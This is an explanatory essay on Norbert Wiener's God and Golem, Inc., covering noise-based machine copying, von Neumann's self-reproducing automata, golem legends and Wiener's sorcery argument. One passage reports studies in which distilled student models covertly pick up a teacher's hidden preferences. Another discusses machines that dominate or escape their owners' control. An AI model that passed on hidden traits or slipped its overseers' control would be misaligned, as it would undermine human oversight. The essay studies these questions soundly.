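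A harder problem is behavior that the noise almost never triggers. Suppose the black box is a combination lock that opens only when the signs of 20 successive readings match one particular sequence. Random noise will match it about once in a million tries. A copy with a limited number of white boxes could be right nearly all the time and still be useless as a lock. Wiener judged copies by their average squared error, which would be tiny here. His conclusion that the response to noise reveals the response to everything else holds in the limit of unlimited time and white boxes.

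The measuring half of the method has nevertheless been useful. Zabolotnii credits Lee and Schetzen with turning it into a practical procedure. Neuroscientists feed white noise into nerve cells and compare it with the electrical pulses that come out. *Single neuron computation* reports that this has identified the features of the input that matter to the cells.

AI developers now copy behavior in a similar way when they train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", a method called distillation. Wiener wanted his copy to do everything the original did, while developers usually want to copy only some of the teacher's behavior, though the student may pick up more. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student trained only on number sequences from a teacher with a favorite animal could come to prefer the same animal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing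 and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and found it with politicians too. One of their students mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference, but another model hardly changed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences can also pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers alone came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, even if the teacher hated it. This probably happens because the same weights in a neural network affect many kinds of answer, so training on one kind can change another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when student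 and teacher derive from the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small set of added weights.

### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented his method to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that any analogy with living things was superficial. A machine's parts are iron and brass, whose fine chemical structure has nothing to do with how it works, while living matter is organized down to its molecules. Biologists also knew how genes multiply. The two strands of DNA separate, and each gathers the molecules it needs to rebuild the other.

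Wiener agreed that the details differed, but he answered that Gabor's methods were less rigid than his own and might be closer to life. He added that fine structure also mattered in the new solid-state electronics, and that living things were probably not alive below the level of molecules either. He also thought the template explanation was incomplete, because something had to guide the loose molecules to their places. He suspected some form of radiation, and in *Cybernetics* he suggested that the frequencies of molecular spectra might carry the identity of biological substances.

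That suggestion turned out to be wrong. Molecules reach the DNA strand by random motion, the right ones stay because their shapes and chemical bonds fit, and enzymes join them together. Wiener's more abstract comparison has held up better. In both processes, material that could take many forms takes a particular one because something with that form is already there. He called the two processes "philosophically very similar", and compared the hostility to such ideas with the older condemnation of sorcery. But the biochemists had a better reason than hostility for resisting the comparison, since a similarity this general does not explain how a cell works.

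### Copying errors as variation

Wiener's machines vary because the copying is never exact. In the squaring example, averaging 10,000 independent readings would typically leave the setting of the third white box off by about 0.06, or 4 percent. If the setting comes out at 1.48 instead of 1.41, the new machine will respond a little too strongly to large inputs. If that machine is then used as the black box for another round of copying, the correct setting for that round becomes 1.48, so the next machine will have the original error plus a small new one.

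The first copy acts like the black box but may have a completely different structure. When Wiener copies that copy, he makes one set of white boxes from another, so later generations share their parents' structure as well as their behavior.

This gives machines heredity and variation, but nothing in the procedure favors one copy over another, and Wiener doesn't explain where selection would come from. Someone would have to keep the better machines by some standard, or the machines would have to compete for something they needed. The variation is also narrow. An error can change the setting of a white box but cannot add a new one, so the machines can never become more complicated than the set of white boxes they started with.

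### Von Neumann's automaton

Wiener knew that John von Neumann had already worked on machines that reproduce. He said that von Neumann had answered the question of whether a machine could have enough parts, in a complicated enough arrangement, to reproduce itself, while he was looking for an actual procedure. Von Neumann presented his answer in lectures in the late 1940s, and his colleague Arthur Burks edited them after his death. In the published version, von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, imagines a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, artificial muscles, and devices that join or cut. The machine has three units:

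- A *constructor* builds any machine from a description of it and uses up the description as it works.
- A *copier* turns one description into two.
- A *controller* operates the other two in the right order.

The machine also carries a description of all three units, coded as a chain of girders. The controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It then has the constructor build a new set of units from one duplicate, attaches the other to them, and releases the new machine. The new machine is the same as the old one and can repeat the process. Because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, the description does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever.

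Von Neumann's machine can also evolve. Its description may include an extra device, which the machine builds along with its offspring. A random change to that part of the description produces a different device, and later generations inherit the change. A change to the description of the three basic units usually makes the offspring sterile. Von Neumann compared these changes to mutations and the description to genes. Cells use DNA in the same two ways that the machine uses its description, copying it and following it to build proteins. He thought machines below a certain size could only make simpler machines, while those above it could make machines more complicated than themselves.

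Von Neumann copied a description of the machine because copying a working machine directly might change it before the copy was finished. The copier would have to stimulate each part and observe the result, and stimulating one part might set off others. Wiener's method also stimulates a working machine, but it avoids this problem because it doesn't try to identify the parts. It also assumes that the machine responds to a given input in the same way whenever the input comes, so the testing does no lasting harm. However, Wiener's method copies only what the machine does and doesn't show how to build it.

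Von Neumann also warned against choosing parts that are too large. Someone who starts with parts as capable as whole organisms has assumed what he wants to explain. By this test, Wiener assumes too much. The white boxes, noise generator, multipliers and averaging circuits all come ready-made, and somebody has to connect them. The black box supplies the pattern for the copy but doesn't build anything. The copy cannot produce another unless somebody connects it to a new set of white boxes.

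Wiener compared his method to the way a virus multiplies in its host, and a virus also depends on apparatus it did not make. But the virus sets that apparatus to work itself, whereas an engineer has to do this for the black box. Von Neumann also assumed a supply of parts and postponed the question of fuel. His design comes much closer to a machine that makes another in its own image, but it existed only on paper, and he guessed that the smallest such machine would need millions of parts. Wiener's method reproduces less, but an engineer of the time could have begun building the apparatus with parts from a catalog.

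## What is a golem, and how did writers of the 1960s compare computers to it?

A golem, in Jewish tradition, is an artificial man, usually made of clay, whose maker brings him to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God. Wiener's title alludes to the best-known version, in which Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, a famous scholar who died in 1609, makes a golem as a servant. As far as anyone knows, storytellers began crediting Loew with a golem only in the nineteenth century. The idea of an artificial man is much older, but for most of its history the golem did no work and, once finished, endangered nobody.

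The word *golem* appears once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, for the speaker's unfinished body as God saw it before birth. Scholars disagree about whether that body had a shape yet, as Ambrus (2020) explains in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, thought it did not, while Moshe Idel, who wrote a comprehensive study of the golem, argues that it was an embryo with a human form. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and stories, uses the word for Adam on the day of his creation. God gathered Adam's dust in the first hour, made it into a golem in the second, and gave it a soul in the fourth.

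### Rava's man and the Book of Creation

The Talmud tells a story of an artificial man, in the tractate Sanhedrin, but does not call him a golem. Rava, a leading rabbi of the fourth century, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. When the man does not answer him, Zeira concludes that a fellow scholar made him and tells him to return to his dust. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, notes that the passage does not explain why Rava sends the man or why Zeira destroys him, and does not openly condemn Rava for making him. In the next lines, two rabbis create a calf every Friday by studying a book, and then eat the calf.

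The book was *Sefer Yetzirah*, the Book of Creation, which an unknown author wrote sometime between the third and sixth centuries. In it, God creates the world by combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, which form 231 pairs, and Abraham later succeeds in combining them as God did. Medieval readers found a method for making a man in the book, though it contains no explicit recipe. In the eleventh century, the commentator Rashi said that Rava had used it. Eleazar of Worms (c. 1176–1238) gave instructions, which are translated in Sefaria's source collection *The Golem*. He told the makers to wear white, work in company, knead running water into soil from a mountain that nobody has plowed, and then recite the letter combinations limb by limb.

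According to the Jewish Virtual Library, one early account says such creation was purely for contemplation, not for making a servant. When the sages wanted to eat the calf they had created, they forgot everything they had learned. The danger lay in the procedure itself, and Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic, warned that getting a letter wrong would displace the corresponding limb of the person reciting it.

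The word on the forehead comes from the same period. In one story the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years and make a man with *emet*, "truth", on his forehead. The man asks them to unmake him, so they erase the first letter, aleph, which leaves *met*, "dead", and he turns to ashes. In a longer version the man's forehead bears the words "The Lord God is truth", and he scrapes off the aleph himself with a knife. He explains this with a parable about an architect who teaches two men his trade, who then set up on their own and take his customers by charging less. If two people can make a man, he says, others will believe that there is no God but those two. Jeremiah unmakes him by reversing the letters and concludes that one should study these matters to know God's power, but not practice them.

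### Chelm and Prague

By the seventeenth century the golem had become a servant. A Polish manuscript from between 1630 and 1660 says that the sixteenth-century rabbi Elijah of Chelm made a man who did hard work for him for a long time. It doesn't mention the man doing any harm. The first known account of a dangerous golem is a letter by a German Christian, Christoph Arnold, which the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. Arnold writes that Polish Jews make golems to do housework, and that the golems grow a little every day, so the household erases the aleph from their foreheads before they become a threat. In his account, Rabbi Elijah let his golem grow until he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to take off his boots so that it would bend down, then erased the letter. The golem turned back into clay, fell on him and crushed him.

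Rabbi Jacob Emden, a descendant of Elijah, told a milder version in the eighteenth century, in which the golem only scratched its maker. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, argues that the modern legend owes much to Christian writers, some of whom used it to accuse Jews of sorcery. It is therefore doubtful that the uncontrollable golem comes from ancient Jewish wisdom. Emden's version shows that Jews told the story too, but the earliest surviving account is Arnold's.

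The earliest known text that connects the golem with Rabbi Loew dates from 1834, 225 years after his death. In 1847 the physician Leopold Weisel published a version in which Rabbi Loew puts a paper with God's name in the golem's mouth, and the golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets. Every Friday the rabbi removes the name so that the golem can rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem tears down houses and uproots trees until he pulls out the name. Weisel compares the golem to the broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". According to Gelbin, he also describes the rabbi as a skilled mechanic and the golem as his automaton, so the comparison with machines is a century older than the electronic computer.

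Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg gave the Prague legend its familiar modern form in 1909. He claimed to be publishing a 300-year-old manuscript, but he had written it himself, and Chayim Bloch soon plagiarized it in German. In this version, Loew makes the golem to protect the Jews of Prague from their persecutors, and it rarely gets out of control. In one comic episode, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fill some barrels with water for Passover, and it keeps fetching water until the house floods. Some believers still argue that Loew really made a golem and that fear of Christian censors explains why no early account exists. The Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* disputes this argument.

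| Version | What gives life | What goes wrong | Maker's fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmud | Not stated | The man cannot answer | Unharmed |
| Jeremiah and Ben Sira | Letter combinations; *emet* on the forehead | The man warns that people will forget God | Unharmed |
| Chelm (Arnold) | God's name; *emet* on the forehead | It outgrows its maker's reach | Crushed |
| Chelm (Emden) | God's name on the forehead | It resists as its maker unmakes it | Scratched |
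| Prague (Weisel) | God's name in the mouth | It rages on the Sabbath | Unharmed |
| Prague (Rosenberg) | Incantations over river mud | It floods the house | Unharmed |

Modern retellings often combine these stories. In *S. Toulmin's Cosmopolis*, an online discussion, a computer scientist tells of a golem that saves the Jews of Prague, floods the house, loses the aleph from its forehead and crushes Rabbi Loew. The speaker blames the rabbi for leaving out a termination condition, the rule that tells a program when to stop. That explanation fits the flood, but the trouble in Arnold's story comes from the golem's size, and in Weisel's from a forgotten routine.

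### The golem in Wiener's books

Wiener used hardly any of this. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he mentioned the golem in a short history of automata arranged by the technology of each age. The age of magic had the "bizarre and sinister" golem, which the rabbi of Prague brought to life by blasphemously using God's name. Newton's age had clockwork figures, the nineteenth century had heat engines, and his own age had machines that opened doors with photocells or aimed guns by radar.

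In *God and Golem, Inc.* the golem appears only twice apart from the title. Wiener begins Chapter V by claiming that two centuries earlier, the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who said he could make machines that learn or reproduce, unless he convinced a great patron that he could turn base metals into gold, as Rabbi Loew had convinced the Emperor Rudolf II. Wiener mentions in passing that Loew also claimed to have brought a golem to life. His comparison is between patrons, since he says that an inventor whose magic was useful to a computer company could now cast black spells without personal risk. Loew met Rudolf in 1592, but no reliable account survives of what they discussed.

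Wiener returns to the golem in the last paragraph of the book, where he calls the machine its "modern counterpart" and adds that he has already said so. He had not said it earlier in the book, at least not in those words, though he may have said it in the lectures.

Wiener's golem never grows, rages or disobeys. The New Atlantis calls its part in the book minuscule and notes that Wiener took his warnings from other tales. Ambrus instead treats the golem as a distillation of Wiener's philosophy and refers to game-playing machines as golems. Wiener never calls Samuel's checkers program a golem, so this comparison is Ambrus's. Ambrus also credits Wiener with first using the golem explicitly as an allegory for new technology. Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", had already called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production", as Gelbin quotes him.

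Wiener gave no source for the legend in either book. He could have heard it at home, since his father published a history of Yiddish literature in 1899. But his parents hid from him that he was Jewish, and he wrote in his autobiography that he found out at fifteen. He could also have learned it from Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem* (1915) or Paul Wegener's 1920 film, in which Rabbi Loew performs magic before the emperor. Wiener's few details are too common to identify his source. The film is plausible, but Prague had older legends about the rabbi and the emperor.

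### Scholem's speech to a computer

Scholem worked out the comparison in much more detail. The Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, had started using its first computer, WEIZAC, in 1955 and completed a replacement in 1963. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* relates that Scholem suggested naming the new machine Golem Aleph, after the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Chaim Pekeris, the mathematician responsible for it, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why. Scholem did so on 17 June 1965. (Lilla, in *Ignorance and Bliss*, dates the speech to 1969, but Scholem had published it in the magazine *Commentary* by 1966.)

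The machine was built for calculation. JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, a news agency report, gives its cost as $800,000 and its accuracy as 19 decimal places, compared with 13 for the American design the institute had based it on. It could plot ocean tides and currents, and Pekeris hoped to build a "Super Golem" that would forecast the next day's weather.

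Scholem first compared the alphabets of the old golem and the new one, the computer. The old golem depended on combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, while the new one needed only 0 and 1, into which everything else could be translated. He thought the old Kabbalists, the Jewish mystics who studied such combinations, would have welcomed the simplification. Both golems also needed energy, which the old one got from God's name and the new one from electricity.

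The comparison of letters to digits is clever, but the letters in *Sefer Yetzirah* have creative power of their own, whereas a computer's circuits do with digits only what people built them to do. Samuel made this point when he told Wiener that a machine is not a genie.

Scholem then turned to the differences. The golem of Prague looked like a man, whereas the computer had no external beauty, and he hoped to learn in due time what spiritual beauties it had inside. The old golem grew, while computers would shrink as engineers improved them. Most importantly, Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but the computer seemed able "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on their greater success. This description fits Samuel's program better than the computer Scholem was discussing, which calculated tides. Scholem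 named Wiener and von Neumann as spiritual descendants of Rabbi Loew, but he did not mention Wiener's worry that a machine that learns may defeat its maker.

It is hard to tell how seriously Scholem meant the rest. Ambrus finds in the speech an argument that computers, like golems, may make God obsolete as a creator, as Jeremiah's golem had feared. But Scholem also complained that the institute had funded applied mathematics instead of his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic. He ended by asking the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world."

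### Could a robot be a person in Jewish law?

Azriel Rosenfeld (1966), in *Religion and the Robot*, used the golem to answer a legal question. Rosenfeld, an ordained rabbi and professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, published the article in *Tradition*, an Orthodox Jewish journal. He thought no existing computer could think but knew of no reason why one never would. By "robot" he meant a computer that passes Alan Turing's test, meaning that an interrogator who converses with it by teletype cannot tell that it is not human, however long and ingeniously he tries. Rosenfeld expected such a robot to demand the vote and union hours, and perhaps to ask to convert to Judaism.

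Rosenfeld considered three possible requirements for being human in Jewish law: human parents, human form, and intelligence. Earlier rulings showed that a person born to human parents needs neither human form nor intelligence to count as human. Rabbi Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague, for example, had ruled that anyone who let a severely deformed baby die would be committing murder. Human parentage is therefore sufficient, but Rosenfeld also wanted to know whether it is necessary. The golem was the nearest precedent for that question.

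Emden's father, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, known as the Hakham Tzvi, had asked whether a man like Rava's could count toward the ten people needed for certain prayers. He considered treating the creature as its maker's child, because tradition regards the works of the righteous as their offspring. He decided against counting it because Zeira had destroyed it. Emden added that it had no intelligence and was only an animal in human shape. Rosenfeld noticed that nearly all the later authorities cited this lack of intelligence, and that none excluded the golem simply for having no parents. He inferred that an intelligent golem, which could have answered Zeira, "might well have been regarded as human."

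This argument relies heavily on what the authorities left out, and the Hakham Tzvi's ruling supports it less than Rosenfeld suggests. In the translation on Sefaria, the Hakham Tzvi argues that Zeira did not commit murder when he killed the man Rava made, because the biblical law covers only a person formed inside a mother. He then reasons that Zeira would not have destroyed something useful, so the creature could not have been of use for prayer. An intelligent golem would have no mother either, so killing it would not be murder by this argument. Rosenfeld treats the point about mothers as a narrow one about the death penalty, but elsewhere he repeatedly assumes that a creature one may kill cannot be human. Rabbi Gershon Leiner offered better support in the late nineteenth century. He held that Rava could have made a complete human being if he had been without sin, and pointed out that Adam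 had no mother.

Rosenfeld thought his question might seem much less far-fetched in a few decades. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute typed conversations judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Rosenfeld's test is harder because it has no time limit, but machines that fail to answer when spoken to are no longer typical.

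A more recent opinion in Jewish law treats the maker as an owner instead of a parent. According to *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, after someone asked Israel's patent office to grant a patent to a machine, Michael Vigoda, an expert in Jewish law, compared AI to fruit, pigeons, honey and servants. He concluded that an AI's creator owns whatever the AI invents, and the office refused the patent.

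Rosenfeld did not think building such machines was a sin. One medieval commentator had even explained *Sefer Yetzirah* as natural science that Rava had used to make a figure of dust look like a man. Rosenfeld wrote at the end, "Let us build our golems in the sight of God." He discussed what a robot might be entitled to, but not who would be responsible for the harm it did.

### What the maker has to do

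The storytellers do not usually state a rule about the maker's duties, but their plots depend on those duties. Weisel's Rabbi Loew has a safe routine and neglects it once. Jewish law forbids both creating and destroying on the Sabbath, but the Sabbath has not yet begun in the city's oldest synagogue, so he still has time to run and stop the golem. Afterward he gives up making such servants. Arnold's Rabbi Elijah knows how to unmake his golem, watches it grow, and can see that it is time to act, but he waits until he can no longer do so safely. Wiener worried about a different failure, in which an operator has his hand on the switch but cannot tell when to use it.

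In the Talmud, by contrast, Rava makes the creature and sends it to Zeira without explanation, and Zeira finds out what it is by questioning it, then ends the experiment. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the later golem obeyed only its creator, and only its creator could undo it. Letting someone else end the experiment seems safer, since that works even if the maker is dead, forgetful or proud of his creation.

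None of these stories deals with payment for damage. Weisel mentions the ruined houses but not who rebuilt them. The story closest to an official inquiry appears in a seventeenth-century book by the scholar Joseph Delmedigo. In it, the poet Solomon ibn Gabirol makes a woman to serve him, and someone denounces him to the authorities. He satisfies them by showing that she is not a complete creature and taking her apart into pieces of wood and hinges.

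The versions of the golem legend differ so much that at least one can support almost any lesson, so it is easy to read too much into the legend. Rabbi Byron Sherwin drew lessons for biotechnology from it in *Golems Among Us* (2004), including the importance of knowing when to stop. The New Atlantis objects that it is often unclear whether he gets his conclusions from the legend or brings them to it.

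The legend is also a misleading guide to learning machines. Arnold's golem grows larger every day, which anyone in the house can see, but a machine that changes its weights may look the same from outside until it does something unexpected. Weisel's golem abandons its work and smashes things, whereas a learning machine can do harm while getting better at exactly what its designer told it to do. Rosenberg's water-carrier is closer because it keeps following its order, but it does not learn either. Erasing one letter disposes of a golem completely, while a program may have copies elsewhere.

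The rabbi designs, operates and owns the golem, so Weisel did not have to decide whether the rabbi who made it or a neighbor who had borrowed it should have taken the name out of its mouth. At Rehovot, by contrast, Pekeris and his engineers built the computer, the institute owned it, and other scientists could use it.

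## Why did Wiener call the misuse of automation sorcery?

Although Wiener's title refers to the golem, he took his moral vocabulary from sorcery. He writes that, in many minds, the study of machines that learn or reproduce attracts the disapproval that sorcery once did. He thought this unjust, but a few pages later he himself accuses people who put such machines to bad use of sorcery. To move from rejecting the accusation to making it, he has to explain what was wrong with sorcery.

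### The Black Mass and Simon Magus

His example is the Black Mass, a perversion of the Catholic Mass that outsiders regard as obscene nonsense. Wiener says it makes sense only from a believer's point of view. In the Mass, a priest consecrates a wafer of bread, the host, which Catholics believe becomes the body of Christ. The sorcerer who holds a Black Mass believes this too. In Wiener's account, he and the orthodox Christian agree on four points:

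- The consecration is a real miracle.
- The consecrated host can work further miracles.
- Only an ordained priest can consecrate it.
- A priest never loses this power, although one whom the Church has unfrocked uses it at the peril of damnation.

Given these beliefs, Wiener found it natural that some "damned but ingenious" soul would try to use the host for his own advantage. He thought this, rather than the orgies, was the central sin of the Black Mass, because the sorcerer diverts a good power from the greater glory of God.

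Wiener calls this normal Christian dogma, which is too broad because most Protestants reject the doctrine that the bread becomes Christ's body. But he was right that the Church took such misuse seriously. In 1215, the Fourth Lateran Council ordered churches to keep the host locked up so that nobody could take it for impious purposes.

His other example is Simon Magus, a magician in the Acts of the Apostles who offers the apostles money for the power to confer the Holy Spirit. Saint Peter refuses. Simon gave his name to simony, the buying and selling of church offices and spiritual powers. Wiener has some sympathy for Simon and imagines his puzzled hurt at the rejection of what seemed an honorable bargain. He says that inventors meet the same reaction when they turn down a flattering offer from an industrialist. He also recalls that Dante put notorious simoniacs at the bottom of Hell. Dante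 actually put them in the eighth of nine circles, one ditch away from the magicians and fortune-tellers. Wiener then says, ironically, that simony is extinct in the rational modern world. He writes "It is extinct" three times, first with an exclamation mark, then with a period and finally with a question mark.

Wiener sees a modern form of sorcery in the misuse of machines, whose powers may not be supernatural but seem so to the man in the street. He considers it a sin to use these powers for personal profit or to start a nuclear war, and he proposes to call that sin "Simony or Sorcery".

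Wiener uses "sorcery" and "simony" interchangeably, but they are different wrongs. A sorcerer uses a good power for a bad end, which is Wiener's complaint about automation. Simon tried to buy something that was not for sale, and he would have been guilty of simony even if he had meant to use it well. If the misuse of automation were simony, selling an invention at all would be wrong, which Wiener never argues.

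### What the argument does not need

Wiener says his conclusion holds "whether we believe or not in God". The reader only has to grant that some purposes are better than others. He observes, with a sarcastic reference to Hitler, that people have not yet risen beyond good and evil. He thinks that as long as they keep any sense of the difference, using great powers for base purposes is the moral equivalent of sorcery.

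The argument does not need magic either. The scholar of religion Zachary Braiterman points out in *A Note on Cybernetics and Religion (Norbert Wiener)* (2013) that in the last paragraphs of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener puts his faith not in any dogma but in a universe that obeys laws, which cannot be proved. Spells could not work in such a universe, so when Wiener calls someone a sorcerer, he can only be making a moral judgment.

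Wiener does not object to the study of automata, which he calls a legitimate part of human curiosity. He says that people stultify their intelligence when they set fixed limits to their curiosity. In chapter I he quotes a Calvinist question, whether one is willing to be damned for the greater glory of God, and applies it to scientists who take up heretical ideas. The sorcerer of chapter V also risks damnation by knowingly doing what others forbid, but Wiener distinguishes him from these scientists by his motive, which is his own advantage.

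In practice this distinction is harder to maintain, because a researcher with blameless motives can still give power to someone else. According to an article in *The New York Review of Books*, Wiener decided after the atomic bombings of Japan to have nothing more to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public. In 1947 he refused to share a paper that might help in building missiles. His own motives gave him no reason to withhold it, but he also held himself responsible for what other people would probably do with his work.

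### The gadget worshiper

Wiener says some motives for automation go beyond curiosity and are sinful in themselves. He attributes them to the gadget worshiper, a type of engineer or organizer of engineering who is impatient with human limitations, especially with how undependable and unpredictable people are. He knew the type best from American business but thought it existed under communism too, since people can pursue power under either system's slogans.

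Wiener says you can recognize the gadget worshiper by the subordinates he chooses, who are meek, self-effacing and wholly at his disposal. They work hard but show little initiative, and they are generally ineffective when they are not carrying out his will. He is delighted that a machine can take over some of their work, because the machine is fast and dependable, never talks back, and needs no consideration. Wiener compares it to the slave of Aladdin's lamp, who does not ask for a weekly day off or a television set in his quarters, or even need quarters. If the master's plans are morally doubtful, the machine will never reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". Wiener also suspects the gadget worshiper of wanting to escape responsibility, though he admits that this motive is harder to establish in any particular case.

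The questioning glance is the most useful detail in this portrait because it shows how human subordinates limit what an employer can do. They may refuse an order, report it, or look unhappy about it. An owner who replaces them with a machine removes that limit, even if the machine does the same work. Wiener's description weakens the point a little, since subordinates as meek as these would rarely have objected anyway. Companies can build machines that refuse some orders, as chatbot makers now do, but then the company decides which ones.

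"Gadget worshiper" is an odd name for a man who wants something to serve him, because a worshiper normally serves what he worships. Wiener calls him both a priest of power and a sultan with a harem of ideas. He seems to worship power, and he admires machines because they give him more of it.

### The intelligent slave

Wiener's other example of the perfect subordinate is the robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which is a strange choice, because they revolt and kill nearly everyone. His 1960 *Science* article had explained why such a servant might not stay obedient. Wiener grants there that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but adds that it is also self-contradictory. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, but Wiener argues that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought that Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent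 Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. He wrote that as machines became more capable, they brought closer the catastrophe that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen, in which machines take control of mankind.

This is not strictly a contradiction. The Greek slave had interests of his own, such as getting free, and Wiener does not show that a machine would develop interests merely by becoming more intelligent. A very capable machine whose only goal was to obey is at least conceivable.

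A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend. A slave who understands a subject better than his master can give useful advice about it, but the master cannot check that advice. Suppose the slave manages the estate and tells his master which fields to sell. If the master then orders the sale, the slave's judgment has decided what happens to the land, even though the slave obeys perfectly and wishes his master no harm. An owner who depends on a machine he does not understand would be in much the same position as the master.

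In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener says that gadget-minded people imagine machines will relieve them of difficult thinking, as a Greek slave might have relieved a Roman. He calls this "palpably false" because a machine will not necessarily pursue its owner's goals unless somebody has designed it to do so.

A simple machine will do as the gadget worshiper says but cannot warn him when he is making a mistake. If he buys one with enough judgment to warn him, he has to rely on judgment he cannot fully check. This makes it difficult for him to get the silent and brilliant servant he wants.

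### Profit and proper purposes

Wiener puts personal profit in the same sentence as nuclear war but does not explain why it belongs there. A company that sells artificial hands makes money and helps people who have lost theirs. Wiener belonged to a group that worked on such hands, and he writes about them with enthusiasm. He could have used Aquinas's distinction between a priest who sells a sacrament, which is simony, and one who accepts money for his support, which is not. An engineer could likewise earn a living from automation without treating profit as its only purpose.

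Wiener connects profit with war more directly later in the chapter, in a satirical passage about people who play down the damage a nuclear war would do. If war no longer made sense, he writes, generals and admirals would be out of work. Missile companies would lose an ideal market, in which customers can use each product only once, so old goods never compete with new ones. Even the clergy would miss the excitement of a crusade. The passage is unfair to anyone who sincerely believed that nuclear weapons prevented wars, but it makes clearer what Wiener meant by a base purpose. Each of these people has a private interest, such as a career or a sale, for which others might die. By that standard, profit is wrong when it puts other people's lives at risk, and not in itself. This charge is narrower than the one Wiener makes, and would have been easier to defend.

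Wiener also has to explain who decides the proper use of the machines. The Church decides the proper use of the host, and it ordains the priest, who holds his power in trust for a stated purpose. A company that buys a computer has made no such promise, and Wiener does not explain why it should hold the computer's power in trust for anyone else. He replaces the glory of God as the standard with a feeling that selfish uses still seem "improper to us". Many Americans in 1964 thought the purpose of a company was to make a profit, while an orthodox Marxist would have called that exploitation.

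Wiener distrusted both views. In 1961 he published an article in the Soviet journal *Voprosy Filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy"), arguing that every generation or so must reassess what science contributes to society. A considerably longer article appeared alongside it, listing its defects from a strictly Marxist standpoint. He thought Americans would have reacted almost as strongly if he had published it at home first. In his view, Marx had written for an industrial age now past, and Adam Smith for an even earlier one. He called his own position "neither pro- nor anticommunist but antirigidity". This may explain why he did not name a permanent authority on the proper use of machines. But if an owner accused of sorcery replies that his purpose is good, Wiener's argument gives no way to tell whether he is right.

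### Does the word "sorcery" add anything?

Wiener's talk of sorcery largely resembles the part of religion that he calls, near the end of the book, "essentially a paraphrase of ethics", and "abuse of power" would often do instead. But the comparison also implies that the offender believes in the power he misuses, as the sorcerer in the Black Mass does. Critics of automation often argue that the machines do not really work, and an owner can answer them by showing that they do. Wiener agrees with the gadget worshiper about how powerful machines are, and condemns his conduct for that reason.

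The unfrocked priest suggests a further parallel, which Wiener does not draw. In Catholic doctrine, a priest keeps his power to consecrate even after the Church dismisses him, just as an engineer dismissed by a company still knows how to build a machine. Since nobody can take back either power, much depends on the conscience of the person who has it.

The religious language also has drawbacks. It makes machines sound mysterious, which is what Samuel objected to when he told Wiener that a machine is not a genie. Wiener also uses it to condemn a type of person without identifying the decision that person should have made differently. A manager who read chapter V to find out whether to automate a particular factory would learn that his motives mattered, but not how to weigh the savings against the jobs.

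### Early reviews

Early reviewers were more interested in whether the book was really about religion than in its sorcery argument. Writing in Harvard's student newspaper the month after Wiener's death, Crichton called the book "both fascinating and frustrating" but did not mention the argument. He thought Wiener cared mainly about the practical problems of living with machines and treated religion as secondary. He also complained that Wiener jumps from idea to idea like a mountain goat, and that parts of the book are beyond anyone without advanced mathematics. The sorcery argument needs no mathematics, but it supports the complaint about jumping, because Wiener gets from the Black Mass to nuclear war in about three pages without explaining what profit and bombs have in common.

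The book also reached journals of theology and philosophy. Frazier reviewed it for *The Journal of Religion* (*God and Golem, Inc. Norbert Wiener*, 1965) the year a German edition appeared. *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* carried a notice of it in 1967, and the psychologist Neville Moray reviewed the British edition that year for *New Blackfriars*, a journal of the English Dominicans (*God and Golem Inc. by Norbert Wiener*, 1967). Moray expected many readers to find that Wiener's God had little to do with the God of Christian theologians. He largely blamed the theologians for failing to explain themselves in language other disciplines could understand. He highly recommended the book, even at 18 shillings for 95 pages. He too passed over the Black Mass, although it is the part of the book that relies most on Catholic doctrine.

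The most critical of these reviews was David Bakan's *Reviews* (1967), in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. Bakan, who taught at the University of Chicago, saw two ancient anxieties in the book, one that gaining knowledge is somehow sinful, as in the story of Adam, and the other that people will come to worship what they have made. He thought the book was more like a preface, because it ends just when the reader is ready to learn how to deal with these dangers. This is a fair criticism of the sorcery argument, which identifies a sin but offers little guidance on avoiding it.

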